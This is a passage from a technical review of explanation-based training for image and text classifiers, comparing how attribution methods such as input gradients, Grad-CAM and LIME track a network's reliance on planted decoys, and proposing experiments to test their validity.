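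The counterexample network was trained without any loss on its attributions, so training did not push it to hide anything from them. Yet Grad-CAM highlighted 14.7% of its square and LIME 36.9%, slightly more than after RRR. The highlighting that remains after RRR therefore does not necessarily come from a network that learned to evade the penalty. Either both networks still respond to the square to some extent, or both attribution methods tend to highlight corners that hardly affect the prediction.

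### Clothing instead of digits

Friedrich and colleagues repeated the experiment on Decoy FashionMNIST, which has the same squares on pictures of clothing instead of digits. Clothing is harder to classify than digits, and a network trained without the squares reached 89.1% accuracy. The *Typology* gives the matching scores.

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | WR, input gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, LIME |
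|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 99.5% | 58.3% | 25.0% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| Input gradients (RRR) | 98.7% | 89.4% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 27.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 90.2% | 78.6% | 2.1% | 4.6% | 38.1% |
| Influence functions | 96.6% | 87.6% | 6.0% | 16.0% | 34.9% |
| CDEP | 89.8% | 76.7% | 15.9% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| HINT | 99.0% | 58.2% | 29.4% | 27.8% | 51.4% |
| Counterexamples | 99.1% | 87.7% | 8.1% | 24.4% | 31.1% |

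The corrections differ far more here than on the digits, so this table is a better test of what the maps can reveal. The network trained with the Grad-CAM penalty has the lowest Grad-CAM score of the seven, but its accuracy is almost 11 points below RRR's. HINT lowered the Grad-CAM score from 34.8% to 27.8% but did not change accuracy. On the digits, it raised the Grad-CAM score and restored accuracy, so the score moved in the wrong direction both times.

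LIME does much better. LIME scores rank the seven networks in the same order as accuracy does, except for the last two, whose accuracies differ by 0.1 points. None of the losses used LIME, so this is the result one would hope for, although seven networks on one dataset are weak evidence.

Accuracy is also an imperfect standard because some of the corrections seem to have damaged learning in general. The Grad-CAM penalty lowered training accuracy to 90.2%, even though the square still indicated the correct class in the training images. The penalized network's test accuracy was 11.6 points below its training accuracy, a gap not much larger than the 9.6 points for the network trained without squares. Much of its shortfall in test accuracy may come from learning the clothes badly rather than from relying on the square.

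### Penalizing several attributions at once

Each penalty mainly removed attribution from the decoy in the map it penalized, so Friedrich and colleagues combined several penalties in one loss. On the digits, combining RRR with the Grad-CAM penalty gave scores of 0.0% for input gradients, 3.1% for Grad-CAM, 2.2% for integrated gradients and 29.6% for LIME. Adding influence functions lowered LIME's score to 27.9%. They consider these explanations better than those produced with a single penalty.

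Adding the Grad-CAM penalty to RRR did not improve accuracy. On the digits, accuracy was 98.1% with both penalties and 98.8% with RRR alone. On the clothing, adding the penalty lowered the Grad-CAM score from 24.2% to 2.7%, but LIME's score stayed at about 27% and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 86.9%. The second penalty cleaned up the Grad-CAM map without visibly reducing the network's use of the square.

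Once an attribution is added to the loss, it can no longer serve as an independent check. Grad-CAM could provide some independent evidence about a network trained with RRR alone. When the loss also penalizes Grad-CAM, its low score is as uninformative as that of the input gradients, and LIME is the only one of the three methods that training doesn't penalize.

### Reading the scores that remain

It is hard to say whether LIME's wrong reason score of 32.1% after RRR is high. The threshold is an average over the maps, so even a map of random numbers would highlight part of the square. Suppose each pixel's attribution is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Setting the negative values to zero leaves a mean of about 0.40 standard deviations. About 34.5% of the pixels exceed that, so pure noise would score slightly higher than LIME did.

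By the same calculation, the unpenalized network's input gradients scored below the level for noise, at 23.1%, even though the network lost 20 points of accuracy because of the square. A score is therefore more useful for comparing networks under the same attribution method than on its own. A network trained without squares would have given a natural baseline for each method, but neither paper reports scores for one.

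The threshold also ignores the absolute size of the gradients. If every gradient in a network were a hundred times larger, the rescaling would cancel the change and the score would stay the same. The 0.0% after RRR means that almost no decoy pixel had a gradient above the average, so the decoy gradients could still be small but nonzero.

Dropping negative values also causes a problem on test images with random shades. If a network correctly classifies a 7 whose square has the shade of a 3, the square probably counted against the 7. An accurate map for the 7 would give the square a negative attribution, which the formula would set to zero. The score can therefore miss the network's reliance on the decoy in images where the decoy conflicts with the digit.

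Another reason Grad-CAM and LIME have trouble with small features is that they score regions. Assuming the usual pooling that halves each side, Grad-CAM's map in this network has only 8 by 8 cells before the program enlarges it to 28 by 28 pixels. Each cell responds to an area of 14 by 14 pixels, a quarter of the image. A corner cell's area contains the whole square but also a good part of most digits, so a stroke of the digit can raise that cell's score. This may account for some of the 13.3% after RRR.

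LIME usually divides an image into segments and gives every pixel in a segment the same score. If a segment covers the square and some of its surroundings, the square gets the score of the whole segment. An average of 32.1% could then mean that LIME highlights the entire square in about a third of the images and none of it in the rest, rather than highlighting every square faintly.

These uncertainties combine in the skin-lesion photographs, where nobody planted the shortcut. According to the *Typology*, CDEP lowered the Grad-CAM score on the colored patches from 35.2% to 5.4%, while LIME's score rose from 63.6% to 67.4%. Accuracy on images without patches barely changed (88.4% before and 87.9% after). The *Typology* treats the lower scores from the various penalties as proving the "function and usefulness" of explanation-based correction. But the Grad-CAM and LIME scores moved in opposite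 directions, so they don't establish whether CDEP reduced the network's attention to the patches, and neither does the accuracy.

The patches may still have mattered. With the same malignant images, accuracy was higher when the benign images contained patches, by 4.6 points without a penalty, 4.4 with CDEP and 6.1 with RRR. The gap was largest with RRR even though RRR had halved the score for input gradients, from 33.2% to 16.6%. But the patched and unpatched images show different lesions, so the patched ones may just be easier to classify.

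### Attention and human rationales in film reviews

On Decoy MNIST, accuracy recovered while some attributions still marked the decoy. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar disagreement between attributions in text classifiers whose behavior had barely changed. Their extra loss used no decoy and rewarded attributions that matched human rationales, the words that people consider a good reason for calling a film review positive or negative.

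The classifier was a transformer, a network in which each layer updates every word's representation using those of the other words. Attention weights determine how much each of the other words contributes. Ferreira and colleagues first used the top layer's attention weights as the attribution in the loss. They trained 15 networks per method on short film reviews. They measured agreement with the rationales by AUC, the chance that a rationale word scores higher than a word outside the rationale, given here as a percentage.

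The loss raised the agreement of top-layer attention from 35.6% to 78.6%. Most of the unpenalized attributions hardly changed. Attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all the layers, stayed at 27.9%. The input multiplied by its gradient went from 50.7% to 50.6%, and DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the network, went from 57.5% to 57.8%. ALTI, which also follows the mixing of words across layers, rose more, from 59.0% to 64.5%.

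Agreement between attention and the rationales more than doubled in the top layer but stayed at 37% in the bottom layer. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the network was "hacking" the loss, meaning that it met the target in the one layer the loss covered and left its other computations largely unchanged.

A two-word example shows how this can happen. Let the words have values $x_1$ and $x_2$, and suppose a lower layer produces

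$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = x_2.$$

If the top layer puts all its attention on the first position, the output is $1\cdot h_1 + 0\cdot h_2 = x_1 + x_2$. Top-layer attention gives the second word a score of zero, although the output depends on both words equally. The second word's information had moved to the first position before the top layer.

Attributions that cover the whole network are harder to satisfy in this way. When Ferreira and colleagues put attention rollout in the ordinary loss, its agreement rose only from 27.9% to 28.7%. They had chosen the settings by classification performance, which favored networks that largely ignored the extra loss. They therefore also used constrained training, which minimizes the classification loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ among networks whose explanation loss stays below a bound $b$:

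$$\min_\theta\ L_{\text{cls}}(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta) \le b.$$

They set $b$ close to the lowest explanation loss that training on that loss alone could reach.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Top-layer attention, constrained | Attention rollout, constrained | Input × gradient, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, top-layer attention | 35.6% | 87.6% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
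| Agreement, attention rollout | 27.9% | 28.2% | 89.1% | 42.9% |
| Agreement, input × gradient | 50.7% | 51.5% | 67.6% | 81.5% |
| Agreement, ALTI | 59.0% | 68.3% | 87.9% | 74.8% |
| Agreement, DecompX | 57.5% | 56.8% | 81.3% | 64.8% |
| F1, held-out reviews from the same source | 94.4% | 94.5% | 91.1% | 91.6% |
| F1, longer film reviews | 91.0% | 90.6% | 89.6% | 75.8% |

Constraining top-layer attention left most of the other attributions unchanged. Constraining attention rollout moved all of them towards the rationales, and constraining the input times its gradient did so to a lesser degree. The latter two constraints both reduced classification performance. On the longer reviews, constraining the input times its gradient reduced it drastically, with large differences between runs.

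The third column of figures shows that ALTI and DecompX can detect a large change in the network, since they moved by 29 and 24 points when rollout was under the constraint. This strengthens the case that top-layer attention changed without a comparable change in the rest of the network.

The evidence for hacking is indirect, because it compares one attribution with others, and agreement with human rationales doesn't show that the model relies on those words. The small effect on performance also suggests hacking but doesn't prove it. With the ordinary version of the loss, top-layer attention raised the F1 score on the longer reviews from 91.0% to 93.1%, partly because fewer runs turned out badly. A more direct test would be to delete or replace the words outside the rationales and measure how much the predictions change. The experiments also cover only one pretrained model and one task, judging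 sentiment.

### Two readings of one pattern

In both sets of experiments, the penalized attribution reached its target and the others fell short. The maps alone don't show which attribution to trust, but changing the decoy can help. If the change no longer affects the network's output, the penalized attribution is right about the decoy, and the attributions that still mark it are suspect. If the change affects the output as much as before, the penalized attribution is suspect.

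Intervening on the input can distinguish these cases. A majority vote among attributions can't, because the penalized attribution may be right even when most of the others disagree with it. For Decoy MNIST, this would mean painting each test image's square in all ten shades and recording how much the class probabilities change. With 10,000 test images, that takes 100,000 forward passes, which is less computation than two of the 50 training epochs.

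In *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*, Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024) tested networks with changes of this kind. They placed a circle, triangle or square in the background of photographs of three dog breeds, so that the shape identified the breed. They tested each network on photographs with matching shapes, with no shapes, and with shapes that indicated the wrong breed. One method trained the network to keep its Grad-CAM map on the dog. Another penalized attribution to the background in maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a class score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. The table gives average F1 scores.

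| Training | Matching shapes | No shapes | Misleading shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Input gradients (RRR) | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| LRP | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The Grad-CAM loss made almost no difference to the network's dependence on the shapes. Bassi and colleagues explain that optimizing Grad-CAM can produce maps with a clean background even though the background still influences the output. RRR reduced the dependence but didn't remove it. The network trained with LRP did equally well in all three tests, and about as well as an ordinary network trained without shapes, which scored 0.56.

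Penalizing Grad-CAM attributions brought accuracy on Decoy MNIST to 97.4%, so the same kind of attribution can accompany nearly complete removal of a decoy's influence in one task and failed removal in another. Bassi and colleagues saw an intermediate result on photographs of faces, where training with Grad-CAM raised the score from 0.40 to 0.63 when the shapes were misleading, still well below the 0.89 when they matched. A user could not tell from a clean Grad-CAM map which of these cases applied.

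Sometimes both attributions are correct because they explain different outputs. Suppose a network has two classes with raw scores $z_A = 1$ and $z_B = 1 - 4d$, where $d$ is 1 if the decoy is present and 0 if not. The probability of class A is 0.98 with the decoy and 0.50 without it. An accurate attribution for the raw score of A gives the decoy zero, since $z_A$ doesn't depend on it, while an accurate attribution for the probability of A gives the decoy a large value.

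A penalty on the winning class's raw score would therefore miss a decoy that works by lowering the other scores. Bassi and colleagues avoid this by penalizing one LRP map per class, but training slows as the number of classes grows. Combining the classes in a single map is faster, but Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli (2024), in *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks*, point out that positive relevance from one class can then cancel negative relevance from another in the background, which can hide a decoy from the penalty. One of their faster methods adds a second map that contains only positive relevance, so this cancellation cannot occur there.

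Agreement among attributions doesn't prove that the penalty removed the model's dependence on the decoy either. Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues showed in *You Shouldn't Trust Me* that a penalty on one attribution can lower several others while the model's output still varies with the feature.

### Freed networks as known negatives

Once an intervention has shown that a network no longer uses the decoy, the network is a useful test case for attribution methods. Most tests with planted features use known positives, in which the network relies on the feature and a good attribution should mark it. This network is a known negative. The square is still conspicuous in the image, but an attribution that marks it strongly is wrong.

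Testing an attribution method on a feature the network is known not to use catches errors that a test on a feature it does use would miss. An edge detector, for example, would outline the decoy square whether or not the network uses it, so it would pass a test on the unpenalized network but fail on the penalized one. The two networks can share an architecture and be tested on the same images, so the comparison isolates what each network learned.

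The figures from Friedrich and colleagues allow a provisional comparison between the unpenalized network and the one trained with counterexamples, neither of which had an attribution in its loss. With counterexamples, the wrong reason score fell by a factor of 3.2 for input gradients, 2.6 for Grad-CAM, 2.2 for integrated gradients and 1.6 for LIME. Input gradients therefore separate the two networks best by ratio, but they show the smallest fall in percentage points (15.8, compared with 22 to 24 for the others), so the ranking depends on the measure.

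A network trained with RRR is a poor known negative for testing input gradients, because the training aims to lower their score on the square. It is also a poor one for integrated gradients, which are computed from input gradients. It is a fairer test for LIME, although RRR's smoothing may make the network easier to explain than an ordinary one.

High accuracy alone does not make a network a known negative, because the decoy can still affect the network's confidence. Suppose that in counterexample training, half of the images have the original squares and the other half are copies whose squares have one of the ten shades chosen at random. The shade for 7 then appears in 55% of the training images of a 7 and 5% of those of a 3. Seeing that shade still multiplies the odds of a 7 against a 3 by 11, so a network that fits these images perfectly should continue to use it.

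For a clearly written 3, that factor hardly matters. If the digit alone makes a 3 a million times as likely as a 7, the shade lowers the odds only to about 90,000 to 1. For a scrawl that looks equally like a 3 and a 7, the shade raises the probability of a 7 from 50% to 92%. This would barely affect test accuracy, since few digits are so ambiguous, but an attribution that marks the square on such an image would be correct. Randomizing the shade in every training image would remove the incentive to use it.

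Before counting a highlighted decoy as an attribution error, an experimenter should also make the same replacements as the attribution method, on the same images, and check that the output does not change. Every training image in Decoy MNIST contains a square, and the darkest has a shade of 30, so a network is never trained on an image with four black corners. It could learn to ignore the shade and still respond to the presence of a square. Repainting the square in each of the ten shades would then leave the output unchanged, but hiding the whole segment, as LIME may do, would change it, and LIME would correctly give the segment a nonzero weight. This may be why integrated gradients still highlighted the box for the network trained on shuffled backgrounds.

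## Experiments that test the attribution more directly

When the experimenter supplies the mask, the attribution method does not have to find the decoy. In a more direct experiment, the method can mark the wrong pixels, and the error is visible if it does. The paper that introduced RRR contains several such experiments, and later groups have added others in which the model relies on the decoy to varying degrees.

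### Masks drawn from the model's own gradients

Ross and colleagues use the name "find-another-explanation" for the procedure described earlier, in which one network's largest gradients become the next network's mask. Let $\theta_i$ be the parameters of network $i$, and let $M_c$ mark every pixel whose gradient is at least a fraction $c$ of the largest one. The masks are

$$A_0 = 0, \qquad A_1 = M_c\bigl[\nabla_x f_{\theta_0}\bigr], \qquad A_2 = A_1 \cup M_c\bigl[\nabla_x f_{\theta_1}\bigr],$$

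and so on. The first network trains without a gradient penalty, and each later one trains with the RRR loss and the masks collected so far.

With $c = 0.67$, a mask usually contained 2% to 5% of the gradient values. That is about 16 to 39 pixels of a 784-pixel image, and the decoy square has 16. A random mask of this size would cover, on average, less than one pixel of the square. On Decoy MNIST, the second network already matched the accuracy of a network trained on plain digits.

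This is stronger evidence than a success with supplied masks because the mask is chosen from all 784 gradient values. But the maps didn't have to be right for every image. All the images share one set of weights, and about 15,000 training images have their square in each corner. If the gradients marked the square in only a tenth of the images for one corner, 1,500 masks would still penalize that corner. The maps could also have been incomplete, since masks covering half of the square worked almost as well as full ones in the *Typology* experiments. The recovery is good evidence that the gradients located the decoy in many images, but explanatory validity has to be judged for each image separately.

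General smoothing may also have contributed, because penalizing the steepest parts of a function should flatten it considerably. Masks with the same number of pixels in random positions would test this. Masks drawn by an edge detector would be another useful control, even though an edge detector fails as a penalized score. They would outline the square in every image, and RRR would then penalize the gradients along that outline. If this also restored accuracy, the recovery would be weaker evidence that finding the decoy required the network's own gradients.

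In later rounds the networks returned to the squares, probably because the accumulated masks covered much of the digit by then, so using the digit was penalized as well. Ross and colleagues describe this return alongside maps of the networks' gradients. If the networks did rely on the squares, the gradients could still show this reliance after training had reduced their size.

The procedure can also fail when the gradients are accurate. Ross gives an example with two features, where one class lies in the upper right of a plane and the other in the lower left. Either feature is enough to separate the classes, but an ordinary network learns a diagonal boundary that uses both. Both gradients are large, so the mask covers both features, and the next network has nothing left to use without a penalty. Ross solved this by training two networks together and penalizing the similarity of their gradients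 $v$ and $w$:

$$\text{sim}(v,w) = \frac{(v^\top w)^2}{(v^\top v)(w^\top w)+\epsilon}.$$

Apart from the tiny constant $\epsilon$, this is 1 when the gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. One network learned a horizontal boundary and the other a vertical one.

### Two rules for the same images

The artificial 5-by-5-pixel images described earlier can be used to partially check the gradients. A network can classify them by whether the four corners match or by whether the three middle pixels of the top row all differ. The other 18 pixels are irrelevant under both rules, so an accurate attribution for an accurate network should not mark them.

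Ross and colleagues counted where the large gradients fell in 1,000 test images. Almost all were on the corners or top-middle pixels, which make up only 28% of the image. LIME also marked the corners in the nine predictions they displayed for an unpenalized network.

They then masked the corners and varied both $\lambda_1$ and the number of training images with masks. As either increased, the large gradients moved from the corners to the top row. Over a wide range of settings, the large gradients fell on both, which Ross and colleagues interpret as a hybrid of the two rules. A complete switch required masks on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the dataset, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them.

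The sparse masks make it less likely that the penalty only lowered the gradients on the images it covered. The gradients also changed on unpenalized test images. But the evidence that the network changed rules still comes from the penalized attribution. Every image satisfies both rules or neither, so accuracy is the same whichever rule the network uses.

Images that satisfy only one rule would show which rule the network uses. Suppose the four corners match but two of the top-middle pixels have the same color. A network that uses the corner rule should put the image in the first class, and one that uses the top-row rule should put it in the second. If the gradients had moved to the top row but the predictions still followed the corners, the gradients would be misleading.

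Ross and colleagues used find-another-explanation to recover both rules in this dataset without supplying a mask. A third network, penalized for using either rule, had noisy gradients and classified no better than chance. This fits the claim that the gradients had revealed everything useful, but Ross and colleagues caution that the accuracy may be misleading because they had to raise the penalty so high, from a $\lambda_1$ of 1,000 for the second network to 1,000,000 for the third.

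### Flower measurements in a tumor classifier

The experiment that combined flower and tumor data includes the behavioral check that the colored-image experiment lacks. Ross and colleagues paired 100 records from the Iris dataset with 100 from a breast-cancer dataset, matching them by class, so each combined record had 4 flower measurements and 30 tumor measurements. They trained on two thirds of the records and tested on the rest, repeating this with 350 random splits.

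Average accuracy fell from 92% to 81% without the flower measurements. Input gradients marked those measurements, while LIME marked only one tumor feature. LIME missed the flower measurements even when Ross and colleagues changed how it altered the inputs.

This is a direct test of explanatory validity on an ordinary network, and input gradients did better than LIME. The network still classified 81% of the records correctly without the flowers, so it also used the tumor measurements. LIME was therefore wrong to omit the flowers but not necessarily wrong about the feature it marked. The test also treats the four flower measurements as a group, so it can't check how an attribution ranks them or whether it is right for a particular record. Ross and colleagues add that continuous measurements in a table may be an especially bad case for LIME, which works best when it can hide a few meaningful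 parts of the input.

"Right for the Right Reasons" trained a network with RRR and a mask over the flower measurements. The network's accuracy was nearly identical with and without the flowers. It could therefore serve as a known negative, where LIME or another attribution method that wasn't penalized should give the flowers little credit. Find-another-explanation reached a similar result without being given a mask. Its later networks had smaller gradients on the flowers and higher test accuracy when the flowers were missing.

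### Decoys that matter to different degrees

*H-Sets* uses Decoy MNIST to test an attribution that is not used in training. The method uses second derivatives to find groups of pixels that jointly affect the prediction, and a separate image-segmentation program keeps the groups within coherent regions. In the published example, the map marks the decoy patch instead of the digit, even though the segmentation could have biased the map towards meaningful objects and hidden the model's use of the decoy.

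The example answers that worry, but it is only one illustration and has no score. The segmentation program may treat a plain square as a region whether or not the network uses it. By default, the method also starts each group from the pixel that integrated gradients ranks highest in a region, so integrated gradients may partly explain why the method finds the decoy. Running the method on a network that ignores the square, and with random starting pixels, would separate these explanations.

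A graded test varies how much the network relies on the decoy and checks whether the attribution varies with it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) added a patch to a growing share of the dog photographs in a training set and put the same patch on test photographs of ships. As the patch became more common in training, accuracy fell on ships with the patch and on dogs without it, so the network had learned to treat the patch as a sign of a dog. A larger share of the most important pixels also lay inside the patch. A map that marked every conspicuous patch would not have changed, because the test images were the same.

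Training settings can also change how much a network relies on a decoy. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) uses a dataset called Double MNIST, in which each image contains two digits. One determines the label, and the other agrees with it in 97.5% of the training images. Networks trained with higher learning rates generally relied more on the digit that determines the label. For one network design, accuracy on test images where the digits were unrelated ranged from 85.4% to 95.6%, depending on the learning rate.

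Barsbey and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure the share of attribution on the correct digit. This share followed the same pattern as an index of how strongly individual units respond to the correct class. They meant this as a check on the index, but it also supports integrated gradients, since neither measure was in the loss. The support is limited because both measure what the network uses only indirectly. The share in a single network is also hard to interpret, since one digit is brighter than the other and integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its reference value.

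The way an experimenter measures reliance can favor one attribution method over another. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) estimated the true importance of a visible concept, such as a smile, by blanking it out in 100 images and averaging the change in the predicted probability. Their own attribution method also hides the concept and records the change, and it agreed best with these estimates. TCAV, which measures sensitivity inside the network, reached a rank correlation with them of at most 0.32. Tokas and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity between their method and the estimates might inflate its score, and they ran a further experiment to address this.

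### A design that crosses attributions with decoys

Dembinsky and colleagues come closest to combining these tests. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted three kinds of decoy: a colored patch, a type of background, and a tint over the whole image. Each decoy matched the label in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. They measured reliance by showing the networks either the clothing alone or the decoy alone. They also compared six attributions between networks trained with and without the extra losses.

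The penalties moved input gradients and two closely related attributions towards the clothing more reliably than they moved LIME and two other methods that hide parts of the image. But Dembinsky and colleagues mainly used input gradients in the loss, so their results can't show whether a better attribution would make a better penalty. They also leave training with deliberately uninformative masks to future work.

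A fuller experiment would penalize several attributions, such as input gradients, expected gradients, contextual decomposition and Grad-CAM, as well as a score known to be a poor explanation, such as the sum of the squared weights leaving a pixel. This would show how often penalizing an invalid attribution removes a decoy, which is the number missing from the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule.

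The decoys should differ in what a penalty has to do to remove them. A corner square, a square that can appear anywhere and a decoy that fills half of the image would vary the decoy's location and size. ColorMNIST would add a decoy that shares its pixels with the digit. Decoy DERM, from Ghitu and colleagues, is more realistic. It puts a small colored patch in a corner of each skin-lesion image and links the patch's color to the diagnosis during training.

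Each penalty would run with the correct mask and, where the decoy leaves room, with a wrong one. Another network would have no attribution in its loss and would use the correct mask only to randomize the decoy. Every version should get the same search over learning rates. In experiments by Barsbey and colleagues, one large network's accuracy on Double MNIST ranged from 42.0% to 95.7% depending on the learning rate, so tuning the control separately could easily produce a false gain for a penalty.

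Reliance can then come from sets of test images that differ only in the decoy. Let $x_s$ be image $x$ with its decoy changed to value $s$, and let $k$ be the class the network originally predicted. One measure of reliance is

$$r(x) = \max_s f_k(x_s) - \min_s f_k(x_s).$$

If the probability of a 7 ranges from 0.26 to 0.95 as the square is repainted, $r(x)$ is 0.69. Using only values from the training data keeps the images similar to those the network was trained on, which is harder when a test blanks out part of the image.

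The experimenter would compute every attribution on the same images for the ordinary, penalized and control networks. A rank correlation between $r(x)$ and the attribution on the decoy would show whether the attribution is higher on images where the decoy matters more. The control without an attribution in its loss is important here too, because an attribution can get worse after training that never penalized it. In one setting with a background decoy, Dembinsky and colleagues found that extra training on the clothing alone improved accuracy and reduced reliance on the background, but all six attributions became worse at predicting which pixels affected the output.

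A separate part of the experiment would use each attribution method to create the masks, as in find-another-explanation, and then remove whatever they marked using the same method each time. Differences in accuracy would then come from how well the attributions located the decoy, not from how easily gradient descent could lower them.

The main comparison is feasible on small images. Five scores, five decoys, two masks and five runs of each combination require 250 networks, and the ordinary and randomized controls add 50. Rieger and colleagues measured 11.2 seconds per pass for RRR. At that speed, training all 300 networks for 50 passes each would take about two days. Searching over several penalty strengths and learning rates would multiply that time.

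### Reading the outcomes

The results could support one kind of validity and count against the other.

| Result | Training-signal validity | Explanatory validity |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution and reliance both fall with the correct mask but not with a wrong one | Supported for that decoy and network | Little evidence |
| Reliance falls just as much with a wrong mask | Not supported, because the gain had another cause | Little evidence |
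| Attribution falls to zero, but repainting still changes the output | Counts against it | Counts against it on those images |
| In networks trained without the attribution, its scores follow reliance from image to image | Little evidence | Supported for those networks |
| Scores follow reliance in the ordinary network but not in the penalized one | Depends on whether reliance also fell | Supported before the penalty, not after |
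| An attribution draws masks that remove the decoy | Little evidence | Supports its ability to locate the decoy |

The table omits the case where attribution and reliance both stay high, because it may mean that optimization failed. Changing the penalty strength or learning rate would show whether training can lower the attribution at all.

Low reliance on the decoy also doesn't guarantee that the network has learned the intended rule. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) tests for this without an attribution map, using new images that follow the same rule as the training images. Tao and Shokri trained networks to distinguish simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, from cats, which have round ones, and then tested them on the heads without the bodies. With 100 training images, accuracy on the heads was 62.3% for ordinary training, 60.6% for a penalty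 on input gradients and 81.3% for their own method, which aligns the network's internal features with those of the relevant area. They tuned the methods only lightly, so the ranking is tentative. Digits in an unfamiliar style could serve the same purpose for Decoy MNIST.

All of these measurements concern a single decoy, but an explanation also has to rank the features that do matter. An experimenter could extend the test with two squares in fixed corners, one matching the label in 95% of the training images and the other in 80%. A network might rely on both to different degrees. Repainting each square separately would show whether the attribution ranks them in the same order as the changes in the output. Testing the strokes of the digit this way is harder, because repainting them can change which digit the image shows.
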